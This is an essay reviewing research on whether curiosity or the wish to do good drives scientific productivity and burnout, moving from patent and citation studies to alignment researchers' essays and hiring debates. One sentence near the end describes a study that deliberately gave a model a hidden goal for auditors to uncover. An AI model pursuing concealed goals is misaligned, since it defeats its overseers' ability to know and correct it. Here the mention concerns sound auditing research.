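People who cared more about money didn't seem to be less interested in their work. Their ratings of salary and of challenge were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01). This doesn't contradict the experiments on the undermining effect, because the survey didn't record people's incentives and so couldn't show whether a bonus for patents reduces interest.

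### The character of effort

Scientists who enjoy a challenge don't work enough extra hours to account for the link between challenge and patents. The predicted number of patents rises until about 59 hours a week, where it is 87% higher than at 40, but people who rated challenge one standard deviation higher worked only about half an hour more a week.

Sauermann and Cohen's alternative, the character of effort, includes a person's choice of projects, how hard she thinks, whom she talks to, how much she shares and how widely she searches for a solution. Two chemists could differ in these ways even if both worked 47 hours a week, the average in the survey. One might pick a small variation on a known compound because it will certainly give her something to report. The other might pick a reaction that nobody understands and, after finding an explanation that would satisfy her manager, keep looking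 for a better one.

Sauermann and Cohen could directly test only one part of this, the possibility that curious scientists learn more from outsiders. People who had attended a professional meeting in the past year had about 24% more patents, but attendance didn't explain the link between the desire for challenge and patenting either.

In basic and applied research, people who wanted job security more strongly had about 10% fewer patents, but there was no clear link in development and design, where the work is more routine. Sauermann and Cohen suggest that people who value security choose safer and less significant projects. If so, motives affect research partly by influencing how much risk people accept.

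Patent counts may also miss work that scientists do because they want to contribute to society, such as checking whether a drug is safe or publishing a method for anyone to use. The survey had no question about the desire to solve practical problems, which Sauermann and Cohen think may matter a good deal to industrial scientists.

### When patenting is optional

Most academics, unlike scientists in industry, don't have to apply for patents as part of their job, so their patents reflect a choice about what to do with their research. *Not in the Job Description* (Cohen, Sauermann and Stephan, 2018) used the same government survey to study 2,094 academics at 160 American institutions. The table compares its results with those for industry. Each figure is the difference in patent applications associated with a motive one standard deviation stronger, and a dash means no significant link.

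| Motive | Industry | Life sciences | Physical sciences | Engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | +19% (with independence) | – | – | +68% |
| Contribution to society | – | +60% | – | – |
| Salary | +16% | – | – | – |
| Career advancement | – | – | −33% | +36% |

Of the four motives, only contribution to society was associated with more patents among academic life scientists. Cohen and colleagues suggest that these scientists see patents as a way to get treatments to patients, since companies seldom pay to develop a drug that competitors could copy. They quote the biologist Susan Lindquist: "Patenting activity is necessary for my life's work to make a difference." Physical scientists who cared more about contributing to society were also somewhat more likely to have applied for at least one patent, though not for a larger number.

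For life scientists, the 60% amounts to less than 0.4 of a patent application, because they had applied for an average of only 0.62 patents in five years. Almost everyone gave challenge the top rating (the average was 3.89 out of 4), so the 68% for engineers mostly reflects a comparison with the minority who rated it lower.

Academics who care about society may therefore do more of whatever they expect to help people, which in the life sciences includes patenting. Cohen and colleagues found much the same pattern after accounting for scientific productivity, so the result doesn't just reflect unusually productive biologists who happen to care about society. But it is evidence about the direction of research, with little bearing on its depth. A biologist who patents a molecule so that a company will test it may understand the disease no better than a colleague who publishes and moves on.

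Together, the two surveys suggest that the impact motive is associated with more output when researchers can choose the output and believe it benefits society. An industrial chemist, by contrast, files patents because her employer wants them, whether or not she thinks they benefit society. For an alignment researcher, the equivalent of a life scientist's patent might be a test that AI companies adopt, and a study that counted only papers would not measure it.

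### Enjoyment and value in one score

Patents are rare in many sciences, so other researchers have counted papers and citations. In *Predicting Research Productivity in STEM Faculty* (2022), Stupnisky, Larivière and colleagues surveyed 651 scientists and engineers at ten American universities in February 2020. They asked why each person did research and matched the answers to that person's publications and citations over the previous three years.

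Autonomous motivation was the strongest predictor of publications and citations. In the fullest analysis, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 11.63% more publications and 22.57% more citations. For a typical person in the sample, that is about 0.8 more papers and five more citations over three years. Being motivated by guilt or outside rewards did not predict either count.

The 11.63% and 22.57% figures fall short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a simpler analysis that left out the other types of motivation, the figures were larger (about 17% and 27%) and statistically significant. The types of motivation overlap, since people who enjoy research seldom say that they don't know why they do it, so it is hard to separate their effects in an analysis that includes all of them.

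The score for autonomous motivation can't be used to compare interest with impact, because it averages three answers about enjoyment ("It is enjoyable to engage in research") and three about value ("My research is important to me"). Stupnisky and colleagues combined the two sets because they were too closely correlated for a statistical test to separate. Someone who loves the work but doubts its value could get the same score as someone who believes in the work but finds it tedious, so the result can't show which of the two publishes more.

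Separating the answers would not fully solve the problem. A scientist may call research "important to me" because it is their career, because they have given it 20 years, or because it might cure a disease. Only the last is the impact motive. Stupnisky and colleagues measured identified motivation, which in a scientist may have little to do with helping anyone.

Differences between fields may also explain part of the link. Life and laboratory scientists scored higher on autonomous motivation than engineers, mathematicians or social scientists did, and had the most citations, averaging 33 compared with 15 for social scientists. Biologists write and cite more papers than sociologists do, however motivated they are. Stupnisky and colleagues left discipline out of the main analysis because the categories were hard to define and some were very small.

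Hardré and colleagues (2011) found that faculty with more intrinsic motivation valued research more, and that those who valued it more put in more effort and produced more. In this account, enjoying research leads people to value it, so the two motives don't compete. But the faculty reported their own productivity, and those who value research may overstate theirs.

### Work aimed at science and work aimed at society

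Citations may also favour one kind of aim, which is a further problem for the comparison. Zhang and Sivertsen (2021), in *Female researchers are more read and less cited*, began with almost 27,000 publications by researchers at Norway's four major universities. Papers with a woman as first author were cited less than those with a man as first author, but their abstracts were viewed more often. The same difference appeared within almost every field, so it can't be explained by more women working in fields like nursing and more men in fields like mathematics.

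After reading a hundred abstracts, Zhang and Sivertsen suspected that the papers differed in their aims. To test this, they chose almost 1,200 more abstracts, about a third from highly cited papers, a third from papers whose abstracts were often viewed, and a third from papers that were both. Without knowing which group each abstract came from, they judged whether the paper aimed at scientific progress, progress in society, or both. Papers aimed at science were more common among the highly cited, and papers aimed at society were more common among the often viewed.

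This doesn't mean that work aimed at society is worse. Citation counts leave out a nurse who reads a paper and changes how she dresses wounds, but they can include repeated citations from a scientist who disagrees with it. Views aren't a better measure of quality, since a person can open an abstract out of curiosity and reject everything in it. When a reader raised the question, Zhang and Sivertsen answered that their counts weren't meant to measure quality.

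But the result matters for any study that uses citations to judge motives. Suppose two equally careful researchers study how doctors use AI systems, one because she wants a theory of trust and one because she wants fewer wrong diagnoses. If the Norwegian pattern holds for them, the first will collect more citations, and anyone using a survey like Stupnisky's will attribute the difference to her motive. Patents in the life sciences may have the opposite bias, because the researchers who file them are the ones who want to help society.

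Zhang and Sivertsen's evidence on motives is indirect because it comes from a separate survey, and nobody matched respondents' answers to their own papers. The survey, conducted in 2017 and 2018, received more than 2,500 responses from researchers in cardiology, economics and physics in five European countries. Men and women both valued scientific progress highly, but women were more motivated to contribute to society and more often considered such a contribution a mark of the best research. A paper's stated aim isn't a reliable sign of its author's motive either, since she may mention a benefit to society because her funder expects one.

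Their sample of abstracts also can't show whether papers aimed at society are more likely to go unnoticed altogether, because every paper in it had already succeeded in some way.

### Reasons to publish

Most of these studies measure how much scientists produce or how much attention their work gets. In *Reflecting on motivations*, Heuritsch (2023) surveyed astronomers worldwide about something closer to whether research is correct. Roughly a quarter of the people she reached responded (3,509), but only 2,011 finished the questionnaire.

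She asked separately why people had become astronomers, why they did research and why they published papers. A single score would not show that one person can have different motives for different parts of the job. In her earlier interviews, astronomers said that they did research out of curiosity about the most fundamental questions in the universe, and that they published partly because institutions expect a certain number of papers a year. An astronomer could therefore be fascinated by dark matter and still split one finding into three papers.

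Heuritsch found evidence of a difference between what researchers value and what the measures reward, which she calls an evaluation gap. She also found that controlled reasons to publish, which arose from evaluations based on publication records, were associated with a stronger sense of pressure. Astronomers who felt more pressure reported seeing misconduct more often. She asked about 18 kinds of behaviour and was interested in questionable habits as well as fraud, because these habits are more common and may do more harm to a field's knowledge.

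The weak point is the measure of misconduct, which records what people said they had noticed, not what anyone had done. Someone who feels overworked and unfairly treated may notice more bad behaviour, or describe ordinary sloppiness more harshly. In Heuritsch's earlier analysis of the same survey, pressure accounted for nearly 10% of the differences in reported misconduct.

Her result suggests that the effects of the impact motive depend on how people come to serve a cause. A researcher who wants to protect people has a strong reason to want her results to be true, because a false one could hurt those people. But if her team counts papers, or if she feels guilty in any month without a result, she may be under the same kind of pressure as the astronomers, and a good motive for doing the research won't necessarily lead her to publish it responsibly.

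### Longer grants and more freedom

Researchers act on their motives within rules that funders set. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares the rules of two American funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and gives its scientists great freedom to experiment. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research funder, reviews grants after short periods, expects results that scientists have specified in advance, and is unforgiving of failure when a grant comes up for renewal.

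According to *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), an article reposted by the Guild of Scientific Troubadours, Azoulay and colleagues identified 73 life scientists who had received Howard Hughes support in 1993, 1994 or 1995 and followed their work until 2006. These scientists were already highly regarded, so to make the comparison fair, the team chose similarly accomplished scientists with government grants and gave more weight to those who most resembled the Howard Hughes scientists.

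They then compared how much each group changed. As a hypothetical example, suppose the Howard Hughes scientists went from two important papers each to four, while the others went from two to three. The estimated effect of the programme would be one extra paper each, because the other group also gained one. Azoulay and colleagues found that the Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and that their research moved in new directions.

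The study didn't measure anyone's motives, so it is weaker evidence for curiosity than it looks. A biologist who wants to cure leukaemia can use the freedom to try an unlikely treatment, and one who is fascinated by cell division can use it to follow an odd result. Self-determination theory would predict that freedom makes both more autonomous and so more motivated.

Scientists may choose different projects without any change in motivation. Suppose a scientist can choose between a safe project that always yields one ordinary paper and a risky one with a 20% chance of a discovery worth ten ordinary papers. The risky project yields twice as much on average. But if she loses her laboratory when a project fails, the risky one gives her an 80% chance of losing it, so she will sensibly choose the safe one however much the other fascinates her. Azoulay made a similar point to MIT News: "The researcher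 has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished."

The comparison also can't separate the effects of the programme's three features, because every scientist in it got all of them at once. The best way to run a research team depends on which features help. If freedom helps, researchers should choose their own problems. If long horizons help, the team should hold fewer reviews. If tolerance of failure helps, a researcher whose project fails should be guaranteed another, even if someone else chooses the projects and reviews them every month.

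The results bear on the disagreement between temporal motivation theory and self-determination theory over frequent milestones. The government grants had nearer deadlines, and a laboratory's survival could depend on meeting them. The scientists who held these grants produced fewer important papers. But a milestone that a researcher sets for herself, and can miss without losing her job, may have a different effect.

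The programme also chose its scientists. If its judges noticed promise that didn't yet appear in a person's record, such as a brilliant unpublished idea, the scientists they chose would have done better than the others on any grant. Weighting can't correct for this, because it can make the two groups alike only in recorded characteristics.

### Whether success breeds interest

Causation might run in reverse, with success making scientists more interested in their work. This is plausible because discoveries bring grants, capable students and invitations, all of which make research more enjoyable. It also follows from self-determination theory, which holds that people become more interested in what they feel competent at. In Stupnisky's survey, people who felt more competent reported more autonomous motivation, and a run of good papers is an obvious reason for feeling competent.

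The studies differ in how far they can rule this out.

| Study | When the researchers asked about motives | What they did about reverse causation |
|---|---|---|
| Sauermann and Cohen | In 2001, for patents from about 1998 to 2003 | Tested whether patents predicted a change in motives, and found that they didn't |
| Cohen and colleagues | The same | Examined changes in motives, with similar results |
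| Stupnisky and colleagues | In 2020, for papers from the three years before | Accepted that the link may run both ways |
| Heuritsch | In the same questionnaire as pressure and misconduct | Nothing in the timing separates cause from result |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Never | Compared changes before and after the grant |

Sauermann and Cohen did the most to guard against reverse causation, but measuring motives in 2001 and patents in 2003 protects against it less than it seems to. The 2003 survey asked about patents over the previous five years, and more than half of that period came before the 2001 survey. A scientist could have filed four patents in 1999, enjoyed the recognition, and then given challenge the highest rating in 2001. In the data, she would look like someone whose love of challenge led to patents.

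Their test of changing motives is also limited because success couldn't raise the scores of the many respondents who had already given challenge the top rating. The average respondent had also finished a doctorate about 12 years earlier, so success had plenty of time to shape motives before the first survey. An early prize might permanently increase someone's love of research without causing any further change in the two years between surveys.

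Reverse causation is a less natural explanation for some of the other results. It would be odd if patents made academic life scientists care more about society but did not change engineers' concern for it. The simpler explanation is that people who already cared about patients filed the patents. Reverse causation is still possible, because a biologist may meet patients her drug has helped, much as Grant's callers met a student.

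To settle the matter, researchers would need to ask students about their motives before they publish anything, and follow them for ten years or more, including those who leave research. Even that wouldn't separate the effect of interest from that of talent, since students who are good at mathematics have usually enjoyed it since school.

### Who is left to survey

Surveys of scientists reach only people who entered science and stayed. Most of those who found research boring left long ago, which is probably why autonomous motivation averaged 4.45 out of 5 in Stupnisky's sample. When scores vary so little, a survey may understate how much interest matters, much as a study of professional basketball players would understate the value of height.

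Selection can also obscure the effect of motives on scientists' work. Suppose that a laboratory scores applicants from 0 to 10 for talent and for interest, and hires those whose scores add up to at least 14. An applicant who scores 5 for talent needs at least 9 for interest, while one who scores 10 for talent needs only 4. Among those hired, the more interested scientists will therefore tend to be less talented. A survey of the staff might find little relation between interest and output, even if every one of them would do better work with more interest. The same could happen with the wish to do good, if a laboratory accepts somewhat weaker applicants because they care about its purpose.

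Sauermann and Cohen compared colleagues within the same firm. This shows that the link with challenge doesn't arise only because interested people join more inventive firms, but it doesn't remove the effect of how each firm picks its staff. Cohen and colleagues made the same kind of comparison within universities. Heuritsch tried to reach every astronomer in the world, but about three-quarters of those she reached didn't respond, and people with strong feelings about publication pressure may have been more willing to take part.

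Selection is an even bigger problem for conclusions about persistence. Sauermann and Cohen included only people whose main work was research or development in both 2001 and 2003, which left out anyone who had given it up in between. If people with a strong wish to contribute to society had left for teaching or public health, or people driven by curiosity had left for universities, the patent analysis would not have shown it. Stupnisky and colleagues likewise excluded 71 people whose contracts included no research time, although some of them may once have had plenty of it.

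The closest evidence on whether motives help scientists persist concerns burnout. Stupnisky and colleagues describe a 1989 survey by Singh and colleagues of 328 faculty at one American university, in which those with more intrinsic motivation for research reported less burnout. Intrinsic motivation accounted for 74% of the variation in burnout, far more than motives explain in almost any other study. The most likely reason is that the questions about motivation and burnout overlapped. Burnout includes detachment from one's work, and a professor who feels detached from her research is unlikely to say that it excites her. The survey also can't show whether exhaustion reduces interest in research or the reverse.

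## What alignment researchers report about losing and keeping their drive

Nobody seems to have surveyed alignment researchers about their motives and then followed them to find out who did good work and who left. The available evidence is a handful of personal essays, mostly from LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people in the field discuss their work. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can, guided by evidence and argument. Many alignment researchers came to the field through it because it counts a catastrophe caused by AI among the most important problems to work on.

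Few of the essays are about research itself. One is by a man who organised conferences and co-founded a company, and another is by a woman who runs workshops on reasoning. Their experience is relevant because they heard the same arguments about the stakes as alignment researchers do, but none of the essays describes spending a year on experiments that fail.

### Values that people think they should have

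Logan Strohl (2023), in *My Model Of EA Burnout*, attributes burnout to years of serving the values a person thinks she should have while neglecting the ones she actually has. Strohl uses "value" to mean a drive to act. Someone who values novelty and beauty, for example, doesn't have to push herself to go hiking with a box of watercolours, and is glad afterwards that she went.

Strohl, who has recovered from burnout, gives a hypothetical example. A woman starts with eleven values, including novelty, beauty, comfort, excitement and the wellbeing of others. Then she becomes frightened when she learns that nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or AI might kill everyone. None of her values can be satisfied if everyone is dead, so she adopts seven that suit the emergency, including impact, collaboration and calibration (holding beliefs with the right degree of confidence). Over a couple of years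 she changes her career, friends and hobbies. She gives up designing computer games, which satisfied several of her old values but didn't save lives. Eventually she panics when she thinks about work, and she can't do much even when she is free to do anything.

Strohl puts the wellbeing of others on both lists, so she isn't claiming that her wish to help is fake. It is also fine to practise calibration because it is useful. The harm comes when she believes that calibration itself motivates her and plans her life on that basis.

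Some of this resembles introjected motivation, since she acts on a "should". But she has thought about the argument and agrees with it, which sounds more like identified motivation, the kind Deci and Ryan expect to last. She may have accepted the argument less fully than she thinks. Or agreeing may not be enough when she enjoys little of the work, which would fit what Woolley et al. found about resolutions.

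The model is hard to test on people who have already burned out, because they can always find a value they neglected and take the burnout as proof that they were wrong about what drives them. A fair test would ask newcomers what they enjoy and what they think they should care about, then check years later whether those with the widest gap between the two were more likely to burn out. Strohl added a caveat that the model is incomplete after a reader proposed a different cause, that people burn out when they feel responsible for an outcome they have little power to change. Taking on less responsibility might help a researcher in that position more than returning to a neglected interest such as watercolours.

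*Saving the world sucks* is an angrier account by someone who decided at 12 to save the world because clever people on a website said they should. The writer says this did lasting harm, and now thinks people should care about exactly what they already care about. This is a clearer case of introjection than Strohl's, because the writer adopted other people's reason as a child, before being able to judge it. The account is weaker evidence about adults who choose alignment after years of thought.

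### Rest as a duty

Tyler Alterman's *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022) gives the most detailed history. As a student, Alterman studied cognitive science out of fascination, wrote songs for his friends and danced until morning. In 2013 he read an article that suggested counting money in dead children, at about $800 for each life a charity could save. He could raise $800 in roughly the time it takes to watch a film, so he concluded that watching one made him a murderer.

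He began working 12 to 14 hours a day, including weekends. He stopped making art, seeing old friends and phoning his mother, and gave up his hope of becoming a father. For a while it worked, in that he helped found a conference series and several other organisations. After a couple of years he began to lose his drive.

His first explanation was that he had ignored his human limits. He went back to films, poetry, dancing and romance, but only to restore himself for work. He wondered how to dance usefully while he danced, and spent romantic evenings discussing the long-term future with his girlfriend. None of it refreshed him. He lost the will to live, and from 2018 to 2021 he spent most of his time lying on mattresses.

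Alterman now blames a philosophical mistake. He had believed in an external obligation that would make him a bad person if he failed to meet it. He took the philosopher Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond and asked whether he would still want to save the child if he were guaranteed to be a good person whatever he did. He would, and 96% of the 697 respondents to his Twitter poll said they would too, though they were not a random sample. He decided that he had been forcing himself to do something he already wanted to do.

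This closely fits the description of introjected motivation, but the theory doesn't cover his failed attempt at rest. He had danced for its own sake, and dancing stopped working once he treated it as a means to an end, much as art lost its appeal for the children in Lepper's experiment. His case is far more extreme, and nobody measured it, but it comes closest in these essays to an undermining effect that lasted for years.

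Other causes could explain much of Alterman's burnout. His schedule was 84 to 98 hours a week, about twice the average for Sauermann and Cohen's industrial scientists. He was taking a wakefulness drug. His friends were all colleagues, so he felt he couldn't burden them. A reader pointed out that he also had a mysterious gut condition. Alterman replied that the burnout and depression began about nine months before the gut symptoms, and that the illness then made everything worse. His doctors thought stress might have set off the symptoms.

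He got worse after taking up leisure again, which is some evidence that overwork wasn't the only cause, although he doesn't say how many hours he was still working. Another reader disputed his explanation, saying that he had been essentially right during his worst period. That reader accepts the obligation and treats personal pleasures as concessions that keep him effective. If many people live like that for decades without trouble, a sense of obligation isn't enough on its own to cause a collapse.

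### Willpower on credit

Anna Salamon (2024), in *Ayn Rand's model of "living money"; and an upside of burnout*, describes a person as a conscious planner together with a set of older drives, such as restlessness, hunger and the liking for company. The planner can get the drives to put up with something unpleasant, but only by using up some of their trust. Someone who drags herself to a string of disappointing first dates uses up trust, and she regains more than she used if one of them leads to a good relationship. In this model, burnout happens when the trust runs out and the drives stop cooperating.

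The title refers to characters in Ayn Rand's novels. One inherits a bank, lends to people he pities who are unlikely to repay, and ruins his depositors. An entrepreneur also spends savings on things other people don't yet see the point of, but she is betting on a product that may earn the money back. Salamon thinks some people use willpower as the entrepreneur uses savings, knowing they are making a bet and watching how it goes, while others use it as the banker does, pursuing something they call good and no longer checking whether it gives anything back.

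On this account, a researcher trying to prevent a catastrophe may wait decades for her work to succeed and never be able to tell that it has, so her motivation has to come from the work itself or the people around her. Temporal motivation theory also predicts that distant rewards motivate less, but its formula includes only future prospects. In Salamon's model, two researchers with the same prospects can differ in motivation because one has spent three years on projects that came to nothing. The formula could capture this difference only if her disappointments had lowered her estimate of the chance of success.

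Under this model, a curious researcher could burn out too if she persuades herself to spend two years on a fascinating problem that turns out to be a dead end, because that is also a bad bet. Salamon even sees an advantage in burnout, since a person who can only do what she is drawn to can see clearly what that is.

In 2026, a former employee of an effective altruist organisation used her model on the Effective Altruism Forum to ask why some people who get too little from a job stay, when most would look for another one. The former employee had stayed for about two years while things got slightly better, then worse, then slightly better again. One morning they arrived at the office, intended to start work and couldn't. Afterwards they could plan only about a week ahead, and mostly played chess and watched videos.

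They answered that the community's ideas made leaving seem impossible. Colleagues told them they were crucial to the mission, the expected benefits of staying seemed enormous, and the movement had taught them to trust arguments over feelings.

The same writer thinks one person can work 70 hours a week without burning out while another burns out on 35, depending on how much meaning, company, autonomy and sense of accomplishment they get from the work. If that is true, overwork matters less than it seems to, but this is an impression from one person's experience and some conversations.

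Salamon calls her account a toy model that has been useful to at least a couple of people. It has the same weakness as Strohl's, because the only sign that someone's credit has run out is that she can't work. A researcher could test it by asking people every week what they got from their work and checking whether a long run of poor weeks predicts a collapse better than long hours do. In a later comment that appears to be hers, Salamon says she still uses the model about once a week but feels that it leaves something out, including how caring about something can hold a person together for years. She has been drafting an essay about pride. Its heroine, a girl in a Terry Pratchett novel, values making a cheese well, mending a chest of drawers and burying a dead cat for their own sake. The equivalent in alignment might be a researcher who takes pride in a clean experiment whether or not it saves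 anyone.

### Urgency and play

Some alignment researchers worry that urgency weakens people's curiosity long before they burn out. Suppose a newcomer to the field loves animal behaviour. She sees a video of an octopus whirling its arms and wonders whether the display scares off predators by making one animal look like many. But she hasn't thought much about such things lately, because people she respects say that advanced AI may be close and she is busy learning machine learning. Though she isn't unhappy, she has stopped following her curiosity when it has no use.

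The people who worry about her regard backchaining as real thinking, but they think urgency often produces an imitation of it, in which someone repeats arguments from a blog post without testing them. They also think even good backchaining tends to crowd out play, meaning thinking that continues because it is enjoyable.

They give several reasons to think the loss matters. A person's sense of what is interesting may reflect knowledge of what is worth studying that she can't put into words, much as a programmer can sense that code is badly organised before she can say why. Someone who stares at a mathematical object until it looks strange, and then tries altering it, may understand it better than someone who only does the exercises. Play also gives practice at finding questions, which matters most in a young field that hasn't agreed on its methods. People who follow their own curiosity are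 also less likely to all work on the same idea.

These claims about depth and originality agree with Amabile's principle, and Lu's exploratory project on the chatbot's character is one case in their favour. But a sense of what is interesting may be a poor guide to what is useful, as it was for Grant and Berry's architects, and curiosity about octopuses may be no guide to AI at all. That curiosity might also fade in anyone who starts a demanding course of study, such as medicine, even without warnings about the end of the world. The worry would look much weaker if newcomers who went straight to the textbooks had ideas as original as those who explored first, but nobody has compared the two groups.

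The pressure can be subtle. An experienced researcher may sincerely tell a newcomer to keep up her other interests, but look excited only when she describes a plan for preventing disaster. The newcomer learns what earns approval, and the need for approval is one source of introjected motivation.

The advice to play can also defeat itself. People who justify everything by its effect on the risk from AI will listen only if someone tells them that play makes them better researchers. If they then play for that reason, they are in the same position as Alterman on the dance floor. Alterman reports a formula that Salamon once offered for truth-seeking, "Rationality for rationality's sake…for x-risk's sake", where "x-risk" is the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad. One of his readers thought this seemed like a trick, and that to be free to follow other interests, people must accept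 that they might actually do less good. Fishbach and Choi's experiments suggest a less drastic answer, which is to forget the purpose only while playing.

### People whom the cause sustains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on AI alignment for most of his adult life, writes in *Something to Protect* (2008) that he grew up believing strongly that he ought to be rational. He says this belief made him better at reasoning than most people, but that he then stopped improving, and began again only when he had a task that mattered more to him than his pride in being rational.

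He argues that pride makes it hard for people to admit they have been reasoning badly. His example is a choice between saving 400 people for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500. Many people choose certainty and feel virtuous about it. But a mother who knows only that her daughter is among the 500 may care more about her daughter than about seeming wise, and so work out that the first option gives the girl an 80% chance of being saved and the second gives her 90%.

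Yudkowsky doesn't trust curiosity to do the same, because a campfire story can satisfy it as well as a true explanation can. This is the strongest argument in these essays that the impact motive makes research more likely to be correct. A researcher who finds a beautiful explanation of why a model makes up facts might be satisfied and stop there, but one who needs to fix the problem has to find out whether the explanation works.

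However, Yudkowsky outgrew a sense of duty, and he doesn't describe giving up interest. In Deci and Ryan's terms, he moved from an introjected reason to one he fully accepted. He also says that truth is fun to have, and doubts that many master composers hate music. So his report contradicts Strohl's less than it first appears to, since both describe somebody who did better after dropping a "should". He is also comparing himself with his younger self, and people usually reason better as they grow up, whether or not they find a cause.

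In a follow-up essay he wrote that when the work is hard, he is moved by picturing a better future, with children who never know the sorrows of the present world, because abstract principles don't bring tears to his eyes. This fits Grant's experiments with the callers. It also suggests that vividly imagining future beneficiaries can partly replace meeting them, although people probably differ a lot in how well they can do this. He adds that when he listens to Bach, he doesn't think about the danger to the world's recordings of Bach. He seems to have kept some activities separate from his cause, which Alterman failed to do.

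Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, wrote the essay series *Replacing Guilt* for people whose concern for the world has turned into guilt. Some of them, he writes, watch television for hours, feel terrible, and use that feeling to work hard the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop before they are exhausted, so they overwork. He considers guilt an unhealthy and inefficient motivator, but a common one among effective altruists. Temporal motivation theory can explain why it is common, since relief from guilt is immediate.

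Soares wants to replace guilt with "intrinsic motivation", a phrase he uses more broadly than psychologists do. He asks readers to imagine that there is nothing they should be doing, and then to ask where they would still put their effort. Someone who answers "protecting people from AI" is still working for a result, so she has an impact motive without the guilt. He implies that an impact motive is stronger and lasts longer without guilt. Self-determination theory predicts the same, but his essays offer advice from experience, without data to test it. Some readers might also find that they would rather do something else once they stop feeling obligated.

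Other people report no conflict. One person who replied to *Saving the world sucks* had decided to try to save the world on ethical grounds, not for fun, and became much happier as a result. Another chose a doctorate in economics out of interest, then learned from effective altruists that small changes of direction could make the work much more useful. Using interest to choose the field and impact to adjust the aim is close to the division of labour that Grant and Berry propose. Strohl's model allows for both cases, since it includes a few people whose own values happen to match the movement's.

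### Telling the explanations apart

All of the writers who recovered changed several things at once. They stopped or cut their work, dropped an obligation, returned to old pleasures and waited, sometimes for years. Any of these changes could have been the one that mattered. But the explanations recommend different remedies, so they could be told apart. The table shows one change at a time for a hypothetical researcher who can no longer make herself work. The last row comes from a reader of *Saving the world sucks* who was grateful for the community's help with work but never felt that it cared about what they were going through. The reader also noted that many effective altruists work alone.

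| If the cause is | This should help | This would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overwork | Shorter hours and a long holiday, then the same project | She returns rested and stops again within weeks |
| Guilt | Giving up the sense of obligation, with the same project and hours | People who feel no obligation burn out just as often |
| A distant payoff | A project whose users reply within a month | Researchers with quick feedback lose their drive just as fast |
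| Neglected interest | Freedom to choose the problem | Researchers who love their problems burn out just as often |
| Isolation | Colleagues in the same room who ask how she is | People in close teams burn out as often as people working alone |

The causes can also reinforce one another. Alterman worked long hours out of guilt, and he lost his friends because of both the hours and the guilt. A holiday probably would not have helped him, because he would have spent it trying to recover efficiently.

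### Who writes these essays

People who burn out and recover are more likely to write about it than people who quietly lose interest and take another job. Such differences in who writes can distort the comparison between motives even if every essay is honest. Suppose that 1,000 people work mainly for impact and 1,000 mainly from interest, and that 100 in each group burn out. Those who worked for impact think the community's ideas hurt them, so ten of them write about it for the community. Those who worked from interest blame a bad supervisor or a dull project, and only one writes about it. A reader who counted the essays would conclude that the impact motive is far more dangerous, although the burnout rates are the same.

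One reader of Strohl's essay reported that in about twenty conversations over five years, mostly with people well established in the movement, nobody had said that burnout wasn't a problem. Many had lost at least a year to it, and the rest knew someone who had. But people tend to discuss burnout with those who are worried about it. Another reader noted that social workers also often complain of burnout, so the rate might be no higher than in other jobs where people try to relieve suffering.

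Memory is a further difficulty, since people explain their collapse after they have settled on a way out of it. Alterman was once confident that he needed more rest, but later rejected that explanation in favor of the one in his essay, so an interviewer would have recorded a different cause for his decline depending on when they met him.

None of the essays includes a measure of the work produced. Alterman thinks his total devotion made him good at his job, and that he is far more likely to do excellent work when he does something for its own sake. Both may be true of different kinds of work, but nobody compared the results. He produced a lot in a short time while he was devoted, which matters to people who think dangerous AI is only a few years away and might accept a collapse afterwards. But the 2026 writer collapsed after two years of friction, so several good years before a collapse aren't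 guaranteed.

### Working alongside AI agents

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do a growing share of the coding and experimenting in AI research. No study seems to have tracked how this affects alignment researchers' interest in their work, and the essays on burnout mostly describe the time before it happened. The theories suggest that the effect will depend on which tasks people hand over. A researcher who wants to know how a weak judge can catch out a strong model may be glad to hand over the debugging, but one who loved writing code and put up with the meetings may lose the part of the job she did for its own sake.

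Under temporal motivation theory, AI agents should strengthen the motivation of people who work for impact, because results come sooner. But a researcher who suspects that an agent would have found the same result without her has less reason to feel that she made a difference, and Deci and Ryan would expect this to weaken her motivation. Laboratories could learn a good deal by asking their researchers which parts of the week they look forward to, both before they start delegating to agents and a year later.

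## How alignment teams and mentors weigh interest against priorities

Teams and mentors have to hire people and assign projects without a ten-year study to show which motive lasts. Alignment researchers openly disagree about how much weight to give interest in these decisions.

### Whom to hire

*Defining alignment research* (Ngo, 2024) proposed classifying AI research by what it studies. It counts research as alignment research to the extent that the work deals with the worst things a model might do, rather than its average performance, and tries to understand the model's internal thinking as well as its behaviour. A commenter preferred to define alignment research by purpose, as any research whose main goal is to make AI systems aligned.

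Ngo objected that this would leave out people who simply want to know how neural networks work. He would much rather an interpretability team hire someone who is fascinated by the networks but gives alignment little thought than someone who worries about how AI turns out but finds the networks dull. He argued that the greatest scientific breakthroughs seem to have come mostly from people with an intrinsic interest in their subject, such as Newton and Darwin. He also thought that a field that picks people by their beliefs tends to split into factions, and that its grants would go to whoever knew the right things to say.

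The historical argument is weaker than it sounds. In Newton's time hardly anyone studied motion to prevent a disaster. If 95% of the people who studied nature did so out of curiosity, they would have made about 95% of the discoveries even if motive made no difference. To learn whether motive matters, we would need to compare how often curious people and worried people succeeded, and the stories of Newton and Darwin leave out the curious people who found nothing.

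Another commenter would rather the team hire the person who cares about impact. The commenter gave the example of Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, and thought he gets more leverage than most of his peers by trying to make the techniques useful. In a 2025 project, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden goal and had other researchers try to find out what it was. But the commenter also noted that Marks's work builds on that of interpretability researchers who don't choose their work by reasoning backward from a goal.

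The participants also disagreed about Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability. Ngo thought that Olah had benefited alignment more than almost anyone, and that he was probably driven by interest in neural networks much more than most alignment researchers were. Oliver Habryka found Olah's work interesting but nearly irrelevant to alignment, and thought that Olah's motives explained why. When someone asked whether he had inferred the irrelevance from the motives, Habryka said no, he had judged the work by his own detailed view of the alignment problem.

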